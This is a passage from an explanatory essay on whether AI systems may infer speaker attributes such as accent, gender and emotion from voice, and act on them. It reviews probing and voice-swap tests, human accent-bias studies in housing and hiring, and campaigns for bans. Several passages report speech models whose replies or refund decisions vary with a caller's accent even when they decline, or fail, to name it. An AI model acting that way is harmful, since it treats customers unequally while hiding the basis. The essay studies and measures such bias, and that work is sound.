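# Which speaker attributes an AI may infer from voice and act upon

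## What a voice carries, and the difference between perceiving, stating and acting on it

A recording of speech contains the words and a good deal of information about the speaker. Listeners infer a stranger's sex, age, region of origin, social class and even competence from their voice, according to *Speaker effects in language comprehension*. Some of these inferences are correct, and AI models that process audio directly can make many of the same ones.

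A speaker attribute is a fact about the person speaking, such as accent, age, gender, ethnicity, emotional state, health or identity. A model might detect an attribute, state it, or answer differently because of it. People disagree about which of these steps to allow, and for which attributes. A pronunciation tutor needs to detect a learner's accent, but a bank has no obvious reason to consider a customer's accent when deciding on a refund.

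### The cues and what they support

Phoneticians split voice production into a source and a filter, a model that *Rethinking the frequency code* summarises. The source is the vocal folds, and listeners hear their rate of vibration as pitch. The filter is the throat, mouth and tongue, which strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. The resulting resonances, called formants, distinguish "ee" from "ah".

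Pitch and resonance together give strong evidence of gender. Men's voices average about 120 Hz and women's about 200 Hz, and men's vocal tracts are about 18 cm long and women's about 15 cm, according to *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*. In *Comparing accuracy in voice-based assessments of biological speaker traits across speech types*, Sorokowski, Groyecka-Bernard and colleagues (2023) played recordings of 208 Polish speakers to 1,561 listeners, who judged sex correctly 95% of the time from a single vowel and 99% from a paragraph. Their accuracy on age varied more. A speaker's real age explained 31% of the variation in listeners' guesses when a man spoke a single vowel and 81% when a woman read a paragraph. Real height never explained more than 12% of the variation in guesses about height, and real weight never more than 18% for weight.

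Neither pitch nor resonance is a fixed cue. According to *Development of voice perception is dissociated across gender cues in school-age children*, boys' and girls' pitch overlaps heavily until about the age of 12, so resonance is nearly the only cue to a child's sex. Adults can also change both cues at will. In *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, men and women who tried to sound larger lowered both their pitch and their formants.

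American listeners rely heavily on vowel quality when judging whether a speaker is Black or White. *Perception in Black and White* (Holliday, 2021) reviews an experiment in which listeners judged correctly 72% of the time from clear speech. Their accuracy was 69% when a filter removed most of the pitch and left the vowel resonances, but only 60% when it removed most of the resonances and left the pitch. Intonation also affects these judgments, but not consistently. In Holliday's own experiment, a rising pitch pattern made listeners more likely to answer "Black" when the speech was muffled and less likely when it was clear. Dialect does not establish ethnicity either, since individual African Americans may or may not use features of African American English, as *From English to “Englishes”* points out.

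Emotion alters pitch, loudness and timing, but no single change reliably indicates a particular emotion. *Characteristics of vocal cues, facial action units, and emotions* cites one study linking higher pitch to negative emotion and another linking it to positive emotion. In *The role of the age and gender*, listeners heard actors perform three moods and recognised anger 84.9% of the time and happiness 67.4%. Those rates are probably higher than they would be for real callers, who aren't performing their moods.

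Word choice and grammar are the cues that remain in a faithful transcript. *Sounding Black* gives "She be workin'", meaning that she is often working, as an example of African American Vernacular English. A transcript would keep that phrase but lose the dropped *r* in "four".

### Where the voice goes inside the system

In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser turns a spoken question into text, a language model reads the text and writes a reply, and a synthesiser may read the reply aloud. Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT's first voice mode worked this way (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025, *The Model Hears You*). The text omits pitch, resonance and pronunciation, so the language model never receives them.

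Transcripts retain little information about speaker attributes such as age and accent. *SPARC* (2026), a corpus for testing what transcripts reveal about speakers, reports that systems did little better than chance at telling whether two speakers belonged to the same age group. For accent, simple text-comparison models did no better than chance when the speakers talked about different topics. Large language models did better, but nobody has yet identified the cues they used.

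Accent can also reach the language model through the recogniser's mistakes. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) cites an audit in which five commercial recognisers had average word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with timing, in which software that assumes ordinary pauses cuts off a person who stops mid-sentence for cognitive reasons.

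A speech model has no such bottleneck. In the usual design, an encoder turns the sound wave into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model works on the result (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Heard but Not Heeded*). Google's Gemma-4-12B has no encoder. It cuts the sound into 40-millisecond frames, and a single linear map passes each frame straight to the language model's 48 layers (Rahul, B. S. and colleagues, 2026, *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*). Neither design has a step that must discard the voice, and an engineer cannot easily add one because words, accent and feeling share the same stretch of sound. Lin and colleagues observe that speech has no counterpart to deleting a gendered word from a text.

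Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, puts a measure on what the transcript loses. For a task with answer $Y$, audio $A$ and transcript $T$, the "acoustic surplus" is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the task is to find out which payment a caller disputes, the surplus is close to zero. If the task is to tell whether the caller is frightened, it may be large.

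A model with access to the voice does not necessarily use it. Billa compared speech models with cascaded systems built on the same language models, scoring their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ultravox sorted news stories almost exactly as its cascaded counterpart did, with an agreement score of 0.93. Qwen2-Audio and its counterpart scored only 0.54 when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

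### Three steps and three tests

A model *perceives* an attribute when its internal state carries information about it, even if that information doesn't affect what the model does. The usual test is a linear probe. Researchers freeze the model, play it recordings from speakers whose attribute they know, and save the vector $h$ that one layer produces for each recording. They then train a linear classifier, $Wh + b$, to predict the attribute from the vector, and test it on new recordings. Careful researchers also train the same classifier on shuffled labels to check that it is not finding patterns in noise.

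Gender is easy to read this way. Rahul and colleagues could recover the speaker's recorded sex almost perfectly from Gemma-4-12B, through to the final layer. Results for accent depend heavily on the test. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.0% accuracy in telling four accents apart inside Whisper, a speech recogniser. With eight American dialect regions, Rahul and colleagues reached a score of only 0.25 out of 1, against 0.035 for always guessing the most common region. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) probed three recognisers on volunteers' recordings and reports scores between 0.54 and 0.70 for five accent groups, but no better than 0.40 for five age bands. Given the Whisper result, the recogniser in a cascaded system may perceive an accent well even though the text it passes on does not contain it.

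Rahul and colleagues and Bourrel and colleagues both stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

A model *states* an attribute when its output names or describes it. This can be tested with direct questions. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about eight attributes and recorded accuracy and refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. Both measures are needed because low accuracy may mean that the model cannot tell, or that its developer has trained it not to answer. GPT-4o-Audio gave the right gender for only 4.3% of clips, but it refused 63.4% of the time, while nine models, most of them open, averaged 92.9% accuracy and hardly ever refused. Direct questions also miss unprompted remarks, such as "you sound upset".

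Probing a model and asking it questions can give quite different results. Koduru and colleagues identified seven speaking styles, including whispering and laughing, from the encoders of speech models with 82 to 85% accuracy. When they asked three of the models to describe the tone, the answers were right between 19.7% and 53.7% of the time.

A model *conditions on* an attribute when its answer or decision changes with the attribute while the words stay the same. To test this, researchers hold the words $w$ fixed, swap voice $v$ for voice $v'$, and compare how often each output $y$ comes back:

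$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|\,P(y \mid w, v) - P(y \mid w, v')\,\right|.$$

$D$ is 0 when the two voices get the same distribution of outputs and 1 when they never get the same output. Model outputs vary between runs and recordings vary between takes, so some difference will appear even between two takes of one voice. To allow for this, Shamsaie and Modarressi measure the average distance between replies to the same sentence in two voices, then subtract the average distance between replies to two renderings of the sentence in one voice. The remainder is the effect of the voice.

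Two voices with different accents usually differ in other ways too, so a reliable test that swaps voices needs several speakers for each accent. Synthetic speech makes the words easy to control but can introduce artefacts.

$D$ also doesn't establish whether a model's behavior is good or bad. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) describes a test in which a model hears one sentence spoken with two different emotions and chooses between two replies. The right reply depends on the tone, so a model that ignores the voice fails. *ParaBridge* (2026) trains models to respond to such cues unprompted.

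### A disputed bank charge

In an invented case, a bank's voice agent receives two calls, one in an Edinburgh accent and one in a Lagos accent. Both callers say, "There's a charge of £240 on my card from Tuesday. I didn't make it, and I want it back." The agent can refund the money, ask for documents or pass the case to the fraud team.

The bank plays each recording 1,000 times. The Edinburgh voice gets 700 refunds, 200 requests for documents and 100 referrals. The Lagos voice gets 550, 300 and 150. So $D$ is half of 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.15. Two takes of the Edinburgh voice differ by 0.02, which leaves about 0.13 attributable to the change of voice. The bank would then repeat the exercise with other speakers before attributing the difference to accent. It would also compare the refund counts, since $D$ measures the size of a difference but not which speaker was worse off.

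Now suppose the bank is choosing among four agents and runs all three tests on each.

| Agent | Can a probe read the accent? | Does it name an accent when asked? | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech model that uses accent only to get the words right | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speech model trained to decline questions about accent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Speech model that answers "American" for every caller | No | Yes, wrongly | No |
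| Cascaded system whose recogniser turns the Lagos caller's "didn't" into "did" | Barely, in the language model | No | Yes |

A bank that relied on the direct question would approve the two agents that treat its customers unequally. If it relied on the probe alone, it would reject an agent that treats customers equally and approve a cascaded system that recorded a customer as admitting to the charge.

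Some speech models have behaved much like the second agent, except that they failed to name accents instead of declining to. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with the same questions in cloned voices with six accents. When asked to name the accent, the models were right 19.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing, and answered "Mainstream US English" in 95% of cases. Yet human raters, who did not know which accent had prompted which reply, found the replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents less helpful than the replies to American ones. The study had only one male and one female voice per accent, so differences between individual voices may explain part of the gap. Wider evidence is needed to establish how much perceiving, stating and acting on an accent differ in real models, but a model's failure to name an accent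 is poor evidence that the accent doesn't affect its replies.

### Four groups of attributes

**How the speech sounds.** This group contains accent, which here covers regional dialect and traces of a first language. Accent is a property of the speech itself, and a system may need it just to recognise the words. Human listeners also discriminate against speakers because of their accent.

**Who the speaker seems to be** covers age, gender, ethnicity and recognition of a particular person. A voice only suggests these things, and confirming them takes another source, such as a birth certificate or the person's own account. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) argues that identities are neither discrete nor constant, and that voices shift with age, gender expression and the company a speaker keeps. Listeners can also agree with each other and still be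 wrong. *The Sound of Voice* reports that people sort voices by sexual orientation consistently but often incorrectly.

Distress and illness are the main examples of passing states. These attributes are hard to test because a label that was right last month may be wrong today. No model that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 50% on health. Chronic illness does not pass, but it is no easier to confirm from a recording.

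Traits of character or standing, such as intelligence, honesty, education and income, don't physically shape the voice the way the larynx and vocal tract do, so any link has to run through accent, schooling or stereotype. The results of Wang and colleagues look erratic. Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored 61.2% on income but 8.0% on social stratum, which is hard to reconcile with a real ability to hear class. Their clips came mainly from public lectures, so a model could also do well by learning what sort of person gives lectures.

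### Four views on what to allow

Supporters of an inference ban hold that a system should not derive certain attributes, however they would be used. Others would let a model perceive an attribute but limit what it states, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o to refuse some questions about the speaker. Advocates of awareness-based fairness reply that nobody can measure or correct unequal treatment of a group without knowing who belongs to it. Still others judge an inference by its use, so they may welcome an inference about accent in a transcription service but reject the same inference in a refund decision.

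## How people treat accents: matched-guise and audit studies

The worry that a refund might depend on a caller's accent comes from evidence about how people treat accents, which researchers have studied in two main ways. In a matched-guise study, listeners judge the same content in different accents or languages, often spoken by one person. In an audit study, matched testers apply for a real flat, job or service, and researchers compare how they fare.

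### One speaker in two guises

Wallace Lambert and three colleagues introduced the matched-guise method in 1960 to study attitudes to English and French speakers in Canada. According to Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, the team translated two and a half minutes of French philosophical prose into fluent English and recorded four bilingual men reading both versions. Listeners in such a study rate each voice on traits such as intelligence or honesty, without knowing that they are hearing some speakers twice. Schiffman notes in a short description of the technique that the disguise works only if each speaker can pass as a native in both varieties.

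A simple model shows what the design isolates. Suppose the rating of speaker $i$ in guise $g$ is

$$r_{ig} = c + s_i + \beta_g + e_{ig},$$

where $c$ is the effect of the content, $s_i$ the effect of that person's voice, $\beta_g$ the effect of the accent or language, and $e_{ig}$ noise. Subtracting one guise from the other removes $c$ and $s_i$ and leaves $\beta_A - \beta_B$ plus noise. A pleasant voice helps both guises equally, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

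The subtraction works only if the speaker changes nothing else. If a man sounds warmer in his first language, or exaggerates an accent for effect, that difference is included in $\beta$. Many researchers therefore record native speakers of each accent, which makes the accents authentic but means the voices also differ. Cardoso, Levon and colleagues note that listeners may judge two speakers of the same accent differently because of their individual pronunciation.

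### Calling landlords in three dialects

Ratings on a form have no consequences for the speaker. *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) tested the one-speaker design on real landlords. John Baugh's experience of trying to rent a flat near San Francisco prompted the study. Baugh, who is African American and grew up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, could speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Chicano English and Standard American English.

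Baugh answered newspaper advertisements for apartments in five areas. He phoned each landlord three times, once in each dialect, in varying order and at least 30 minutes apart. He opened every call with the same sentence about the apartment, and gave a different name and return number for each dialect. The table shows the share of calls that led to an appointment, beside the white share of each area's population in the 1990 census.

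| Area | White population | AAVE | Chicano English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

Standard American English did about equally well everywhere. The other two dialects did worse as the white share of the population rose. In Woodside, Baugh got 61 appointments in Standard American English, 25 in AAVE and 19 in Chicano English. (The article lists 87 calls for Woodside, and its percentages work out only if that means 87 in each dialect.)

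In Purnell and colleagues' study, landlords in Woodside granted requests made in AAVE 41 percentage points less often than requests made in the standard dialect, while landlords in East Palo Alto granted them 22 points more often. Comparing dialects within one area like this makes more sense than comparing each rate with 50%, as the paper does, because there is no reason to expect a landlord who ignored dialect to grant half of all requests.

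Baugh was performing the dialects, so landlords may have reacted to a caricature. To check, the team played his opening sentence in each dialect, along with recordings of 20 other speakers, to 421 Stanford students, who chose each speaker's ethnicity and sex from six combinations. They identified his AAVE correctly 84% of the time, against 77 to 97% for the other AAVE speakers, and his Standard American English 86% of the time, against 81 to 92%. Both results fell within the other speakers' ranges, but his Chicano English was identified more often, at 91%, than that of the two other speakers in that group, at 86% and 79%. Purnell and colleagues accept that this guise may have been unusually conspicuous, which could help explain why it fared worst in four of the five areas.

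Baugh also knew what the study was about, and only his opening line was scripted, so he might have been a little less friendly or persistent in some guises. But a guise that seemed unfriendly should have lost appointments everywhere, and AAVE was the most successful of his dialects in East Palo Alto. His manner could explain the whole table only if it changed with the neighbourhood as well as the dialect. That is possible, but differences among landlords are a simpler explanation.

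A landlord can discriminate by voice only if the voice reveals the caller's ethnic background, and American courts had disagreed about whether it does. In one 1991 housing case, *HUD v. Cox*, the judge could not tell a man's ethnic background from hearing him testify. Purnell and colleagues therefore tested how little speech a listener needs to identify a dialect. They extracted the word "hello" from Baugh's recordings and played the clips, each about 0.4 seconds long, to 50 white undergraduates in Delaware. The students picked the right dialect 72% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

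The students scored well below that average on AAVE. They recognised it only 46% of the time, compared with 88% for Standard American English and 80% for Chicano English, and they mistook it for the standard dialect almost as often. One word was barely enough to identify AAVE, though it was plenty for Baugh's other two dialects. The landlords, however, heard at least a full sentence, and the Stanford students identified the dialects well from that much speech.

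The team then took 28 acoustic measurements of each "hello" and found four that differed between dialects, though none separated all three. With so many measurements, one or two would probably pass the usual significance test by chance. The clearest difference was in the second formant of the first vowel, which averaged 1,195 Hz in the standard dialect, 1,445 Hz in AAVE and 1,498 Hz in Chicano English. This fits the earlier evidence that American listeners rely on vowel quality.

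### Rental agents in Philadelphia, and a national comparison

In *Use of black English and racial discrimination in urban housing markets*, Massey and Lundy audited rental agents in the Philadelphia area in spring 1999, with students from a research methods class as callers. White students read a script in White Middle-Class English. African American students read it either in Black Accented English, which has standard grammar and a pronunciation that listeners associate with Black speakers, or in Black English Vernacular, which combines that pronunciation with nonstandard grammar. The class expected agents to take speakers of Black Accented English for middle-class Black callers and speakers of Black English Vernacular for poorer ones.

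The students made 474 calls about 79 flats, according to Penn Today's *University of Pennsylvania Study Finds Evidence Of Telephone-Based Discrimination in Housing Rentals*. That is six calls per flat, enough for a man and a woman in each variety. Black callers reached an agent less often than white callers, and agents were less likely to tell them that the flat was available. Black women who used the vernacular had the worst results. They had to make two calls for every one that a white man made, and agents quoted them application fees that averaged $32 more.

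Agents also brought up credit without being asked with 3% of white men, 5% of white women and 10% of Black men, but with 21% of Black women who used standard grammar and 23% of those who used the vernacular. The callers read from the same script, so the agents had little information about them beyond how they spoke.

Callers would not notice much of this, because nearly half the calls first reached some form of voicemail, and an agent who didn't like the sound of a message could choose not to call back. In an account of the project for the Population Reference Bureau (PRB, 2000), Massey reports that the results shocked white students but not Black students.

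The Philadelphia design is weaker than Baugh's in one respect, because different people spoke the different varieties. A script cannot make two students equally confident or pleasant to talk to, and the callers knew that the project was about discrimination. But the results depend less on one person's quirks, because the study used a group of callers rather than a single performer. The two studies have different weaknesses and found effects in the same direction, so a flaw in either one is unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

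National data seem to contradict these findings. *Does Housing Discrimination Exist Based on the "Color" of an Individual's Voice?* (Bavan, 2007) analysed phone calls from paired tests that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran in 20 metropolitan areas in 2000. White testers got an appointment in 97.5% of cases, Black testers in 96.7% and Hispanic testers in 98.3%. The differences were not statistically significant.

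Those tests were designed for face-to-face visits, though, and nobody had chosen the testers for their voices. Bavan suspects that they were better educated than average and less likely to speak a vernacular dialect. The department also required Hispanic testers to communicate in English without difficulty. Agents on the phone may often not have known a tester's ethnicity. Bavan also counted only the last call to each agent, so a tester who left three messages before getting an appointment would look the same as one who succeeded at once. This leaves out the extra calls, which Massey and Lundy found to be one of the main burdens.

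Her result is still useful because, taken with the other two, it suggests that the penalty on the phone falls on people whose speech marks them as members of a group, and that other members may escape it until they turn up in person. All three sets of calls date from 2000 or earlier, so they don't show how common the practice is now.

### Job candidates

There is more research on hiring, but most of it relies on ratings of mock candidates. Spence, Hornsey and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, combined 139 effect sizes from 27 studies with 4,576 participants. Participants rated candidates with a standard accent 0.47 standard deviations more hireable than candidates with a non-standard one. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average candidate with a standard accent would score higher than about 68% of candidates with a non-standard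 accent.

The gap was larger for jobs that involve a lot of communication, for foreign accents than for regional ones, and for women than for men. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Spence states the last two results more strongly, saying that listeners showed no bias between regional accents and judged men equally whatever their accent. A policy brief from the Australian National University (ANU) also reports that accent lowered the scores of women but not of men.

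British evidence suggests that both claims are too broad. Levon, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Accent Bias in Britain*, recorded only men, all native speakers of accents found in England, and still found bias. Spence gives American and British English as an example of a regional contrast, but neither is a low-status accent, so the example doesn't cover comparisons between a prestigious accent and a working-class one from the same city.

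Levon and colleagues first asked 827 people to rate 38 accents, by name alone, for prestige and pleasantness. The ranking had hardly changed since a similar survey in 1970. "Birmingham" came last, and "Afro-Caribbean", "Indian", "Liverpool" and "Cockney" were also in the bottom ten.

Real voices produced smaller differences. In the next experiment, 1,062 people heard 20-second answers from mock interviews for a job at a law firm. Ten young men, two for each of five accents, had recorded the answers in standard grammar. Listeners over 40 gave their lowest ratings to Estuary English, from the South East, and Multicultural London English, which developed among young working-class people of different ethnicities in East London. Younger listeners' ratings did not differ significantly between accents. A 2007 study had found a similar age gap, so the bias may not be dying out, and people may instead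 acquire it as they get older.

Some of the questions required technical knowledge of the law. Expert answers received higher ratings in every accent, but older listeners in the South still marked down the two London-area accents, whether or not the question was technical.

Ratings like these may understate what people privately think, because listeners may want to impress the researcher. Someone choosing a tenant over the phone has no such reason to hide a prejudice. Levon and colleagues also measured how much each listener wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Those who cared most rated every candidate higher. Among older listeners in the South and the Midlands, only those who cared little rated the two accents lower.

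### Lawyers, and the effect of a warning

A preference for one accent matters less if an employer can still tell a good answer from a bad one. Levon and colleagues tested whether 61 lawyers and graduate recruiters could do so. The team wrote a good and a poor answer to each of ten questions and had all ten speakers record all twenty answers, making 200 recordings (Accent Bias in Britain, *Attitudes at work*). Each participant heard ten recordings, with no speaker or question repeated.

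The lawyers' ratings followed the quality of the answers and showed no consistent preference for any accent. They were also close to the ratings of other legal professionals who had only read the answers. Levon and colleagues conclude that professionals can set accent aside when they judge content.

That conclusion is reasonable for the lawyers' average ratings, but the experiment produced only about 610 ratings, or roughly 61 for each combination of accent and answer quality, so it could have missed a modest bias. Among the good answers, the lowest individual marks by far went to speakers of Estuary English and Multicultural London English. A few strongly biased interviewers can affect the candidates they meet even when the profession's average ratings look fair.

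The lawyers also do not seem typical of people who hire. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* summarises a later meta-analysis that found no evidence that human resources professionals were less biased than anyone else. Interviewers who spoke a non-standard variety themselves were no fairer. The researchers recommend structured interviews, with questions set in advance and answers marked on their content.

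Levon and colleagues also tested five ways of reducing the bias: warning listeners that accent bias exists, having them commit to ignoring accent, having them commit to objective criteria, telling them they would have to justify their ratings, and reminding them of the benefits of diversity. They assigned 480 members of the public to one of these or to a control group, then played each person recordings of three candidates. The warning did the most to narrow the gap between Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent, and the other two accents. The rest helped only some listeners or some candidates, according to Accent Bias in Britain's *Reducing bias through training*.

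The warning is a short paragraph that describes the bias and asks interviewers to judge knowledge and skills, so an employer could easily use it. But the listeners were not recruiters, and they rated the candidates in the same session as the warning. The experiment does not show whether the effect would last through a month of real interviews.

### Prejudice, guessing and difficulty of understanding

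Three mechanisms could produce these penalties. A listener may be prejudiced, disliking or looking down on the group they associate with the accent. A listener without this prejudice may still guess, from beliefs about the group, that the applicant is less able or less likely to pay the rent, which economists call statistical discrimination. Or the listener may find the speech hard to follow. Most studies of accent bias were not designed to distinguish between these mechanisms.

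Some evidence supports difficulty of understanding as an explanation for accent bias. Spence and colleagues found a larger bias for jobs that involve more communication, which fits employers worrying that candidates won't be understood. But the size of the bias depended on the candidates' perceived social status, not on how easy they were to understand relative to one another. Spence concludes that an employer who says "they're difficult to understand" may be giving a respectable reason in place of the real one.

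If most of the recordings in these studies were fairly clear, we can learn little from them about speech that listeners struggle to understand. The studies do show that listeners can penalize an accent even when they don't struggle to understand it.

These studies are less good at separating prejudice from guesses about ability. Spence and colleagues treat the link with social status as a sign of prejudice, but their measure of status includes how competent and intelligent a candidate seems, which are beliefs about ability. An employer who held these beliefs without any ill will would also prefer the standard accent.

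Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues (2025), in *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They recorded workers in the United States reading a short scripted paragraph about their tastes in drinks, desserts and colours, and gave them a maths test and a verbal test of 15 questions each. They chose 72 of the 522 workers, including 36 with a foreign accent. Then they used AI software to replace each worker's voice with one standard male or female voice while keeping the worker's pronunciation and intonation. They also made a second version of each clip, with the same words and standard voice but a neutral American accent.

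The 1,472 participants who played employers saw a brief profile of each worker and heard one of the two versions. They guessed how many questions some workers had answered correctly, then stated the most they would pay to hire others. Both choices affected their earnings, since an accurate guess could win a bonus and each correct answer from a hired worker was worth 14 cents. This partly answers the objection that ratings are not decisions, although the stakes were small.

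Hearing the accent lowered employers' guesses by 0.33 questions in the maths test and 0.66 in the verbal test. The maths result is hard to attribute to communication, because the questions contained very few words and the employers knew this. Offers also fell, by 3.0 cents (3.5%) for maths and 7.2 cents (7.9%) for verbal skills.

Prejudiced employers should cut their offers by more than their guesses about ability would justify, giving up profit to avoid someone. Based on the employers' guesses, the cuts should have been about 3.1 cents for maths and 10.0 cents for verbal skills, and the actual cuts were not statistically different. In this experiment, then, employers' guesses about ability account for the penalty, with no sign of an extra one from dislike.

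It is less clear whether the guesses were wrong. Taveras and colleagues call them inaccurate because the accent gap in employers' guesses stays the same after adjusting for each worker's real score. But employers who cannot see individual scores would produce that pattern even if they knew each group's average exactly. Accented workers in the pool did score lower, by 0.92 questions in maths and 0.81 in the verbal test, though both figures are imprecise because there were only 72 workers.

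A further experiment gives better evidence that employers were making a mistake. They learned how each worker had done on five of the 15 questions. If accent were only a stand-in for missing information, these results should have reduced its influence. In maths the pay gap disappeared, although the estimate is rough. For verbal skills it remained, at 10.2 cents or 16% of the average offer, so employers apparently trusted the accent more than a sample of the worker's own results.

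Dislike is also likely to have little effect when someone buys a worker's test score online, since the two never meet, whereas landlords and interviewers are choosing people they will have to deal with. In Philadelphia, the questions about credit look like guesses about finances. But Massey also reports that agents made remarks to Black women that hinted at promiscuity, drug use and reliance on welfare, and those remarks are harder to describe as neutral estimates of who will pay the rent. The Woodside results fit either mechanism, or both.

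### From human listeners to machines

All three mechanisms have counterparts in a voice system. Difficulty of understanding corresponds to a speech recogniser's higher word error rate for some groups of speakers. Guessing needs no human motive, because if accent is correlated with missed payments in a bank's records, a model trained on those records and the calls may come to treat accent as a sign of risk. A model can also pick up the effects of people's prejudice. For example, a model trained on the decisions of Philadelphia's rental agents could learn to ask Black women about their credit.

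Human data cannot show whether real models do any of this. The gap of 0.47 standard deviations among human raters could be larger, smaller or reversed in a model, so researchers have to test the models themselves. They have already adapted the matched-guise method to written dialect, as *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) describes.

The matched-guise method suits machines well because a model that keeps no memory between calls cannot recognize a speaker from an earlier call, so a tester can play it both guises thousands of times. Taveras and colleagues used voice conversion, which keeps a real speaker's pronunciation and replaces the rest of the voice. This eases the trade-off between an authentic accent and a constant voice, though differences in pace remain.

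Remedies for accent bias are less certain to carry over from people to AI. A paragraph about accent bias reduced bias among British listeners, though some may have wanted to appear fair. The same paragraph in a model's instructions might work better, do nothing or make the model overcorrect. Giving the model a transcript instead of audio would hide the pronunciation of Philadelphia's vernacular speakers, but not their nonstandard grammar.

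Bias in an AI model would also have different consequences from bias among landlords. Baugh's AAVE got him few viewings in Woodside and plenty in East Palo Alto, because different landlords were making the decisions. A bank that uses one model for every call applies the same bias to all its customers, and they can't reach a different decision-maker by calling again. But the bank can test the model before it answers any calls, which nobody could have done with the landlords.

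## The view that the inference itself should be forbidden

One way to stop a voice agent from treating callers as the Woodside landlords treated Baugh is to forbid it from inferring their attributes from their voices. Digital rights groups have made most of the arguments for such a ban, and European data protection authorities have supported many of them. The European Union has enacted a narrower ban.

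### Spotify's patent and the campaigns for a ban

In early 2021 Spotify received a patent for software that would listen to its users and recommend songs based on their "emotional state, gender, age, or accent", among other things. The digital rights organisation Access Now (2021) asked the company to abandon the technology. Spotify replied that it had never used the technology in a product and had no plans to.

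That did not satisfy the campaigners, and on 4 May more than 180 musicians and organisations, including the guitarist Tom Morello and Amnesty International, asked Spotify to promise never to use, license, sell or make money from the invention. Access Now's *Coalition Letter to Spotify* (2021) sets out their reasons. They argue that a company that tracks a listener's mood gains power to manipulate that person, and that a microphone at home also picks up guests who may not know that Spotify is listening. They also argue that nobody can infer gender "without discriminating against trans and non-binary people", and that guessing someone's taste in music from their accent means either treating one way of speaking as normal or relying on racist stereotypes.

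Evan Greer, a musician who directs the campaign group Fight for the Future, called the idea "racist, transphobic, and just plain creepy" in Access Now's *Spotify, don't spy*. The coalition rejected any use of the technology, rather than asking for a more accurate classifier or a way to opt out. Spotify did not answer by the coalition's deadline.

Other campaigns sought bans of different scope. Access Now and its partners petitioned the EU to ban automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation from a person's name, looks, movements or voice. Amnesty International (2021) and more than 170 other organisations were mainly concerned with systems that identify or track people in a crowd, though they also mentioned software that supposedly detects gender identity or emotion. More recently, Global Voices' *Built for all?* (2025) calls for a strict prohibition on systems that can detect gender.

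The campaigners found official allies in the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), their response to the first draft of the EU's AI Act, they called for a ban on the automated recognition of human features, including voices, in public spaces. They also wanted to stop companies and authorities from using biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or any other ground on which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination. Those grounds include age, language and disability, so the proposal would have covered most of what a voice suggests about a person. The two bodies would have allowed emotion recognition only for purposes such as health and research.

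### Why forbid the inference and not just its misuse

Campaigners often argue first that these inferences are unreliable. The argument is strong for emotion, which people express differently across cultures and situations, and for sexual orientation, where listeners tend to agree with each other but still get it wrong. It looks weaker for gender, since listeners in a study by Sorokowski and colleagues judged a speaker's sex correctly 99% of the time after hearing a paragraph.

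However, a system with high average accuracy can still repeatedly misclassify the same people. In *Computers are binary, people are not*, an article for the European Digital Rights network (EDRi), Leufer describes a test of ten commercial systems that classify gender from images of faces. The systems did worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people. Voice systems might have different error rates, but any system with two labels will be wrong about someone who is neither a man nor a woman. More training data cannot fix that, and a third label would help little because pitch and resonance do not indicate how a person identifies.

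Unreliability alone is an argument for testing rather than a ban, because a company could answer that objection with a reliable enough classifier.

A voice is also hard to withhold. A caller cannot speak without revealing pitch and resonance, whereas someone filling in a form can leave the gender box blank. He and colleagues make a similar comparison with video, where a user can switch off the camera. Speakers can disguise their voices to some extent, as the experiments on sounding larger showed, but few people would want to do so on every call to their bank. A text channel would help many customers, but not those who rely on speech because they cannot easily read or type.

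Another objection concerns how an inference might be used later. The coalition warned Spotify that stored profiles would attract hackers and governments. Access Now's petition gives a more serious example, in which the authorities of a repressive country look for people they assume to be gay. A false label can also get someone arrested, so this danger doesn't depend on accuracy. But it comes mostly from keeping a record. A model that slows down for a frightened caller and stores nothing creates much less danger, so a rule on deletion might be enough.

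### Can classifying someone be a wrong in itself?

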